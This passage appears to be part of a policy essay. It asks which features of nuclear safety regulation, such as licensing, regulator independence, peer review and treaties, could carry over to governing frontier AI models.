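Licensing poses a different problem because a reactor remains much the same after approval, while an AI model may not. A significant change to a reactor leads to a new review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that a model's behaviour can change with fine-tuning or new instructions, and that its supplier may update it without telling the companies that use it. A licence would therefore have to specify a version of the model and which changes require another assessment. This is possible, but regulators would have to apply the rule to each developer several times a year.

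The largest difference between nuclear plants and AI models is that models can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are public. After a developer publishes a model's weights, millions of copies can keep running even if a regulator revokes its licence. Before publication, however, the data centre where a model trains is close to a fixed site. The nuclear approach therefore fits training and internal testing better than release, which suits safety by design.

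### What carries over

The separation of regulators from promoters could also apply to AI, because it does not depend on any property of reactors. A similar rule would require Canada, as an investor in Cohere, to protect its AI safety institute's judgements from ministers who want the investment to succeed. Japan's experience suggests that a written rule is not enough, so other countries would need to ask pointed questions about compliance.

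Peer review could also work for AI, but the nuclear timetable would be far too slow, since the next review meeting is in April 2029 and developers release several generations of models in three years. Yearly reports, with written questions in between, would suit AI better. Secrecy would be a harder problem. Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that countries need more trust to cooperate on complex safety technology because they risk exposing sensitive information. A government may be willing to explain how its regulator checks containment but not how a particular developer trains its models.

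A binding treaty on design would still need the support of the governments that matter most. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one account in the review, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers saw restraint as in their own interest. The United States and China do not yet clearly see restraint on frontier AI as in theirs, although both already answer foreign experts' questions about their reactors.

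An AI treaty may avoid some of the resistance Switzerland met over a rule for existing nuclear plants, which can run for 40 years or more and are expensive to change. Frontier models rarely stay at the frontier for more than a year. Governments could therefore apply a duty on training data or containment only to models whose training had not yet begun. This would spare developers the cost of rebuilding old models and still cover most of the leading ones within a year or two.
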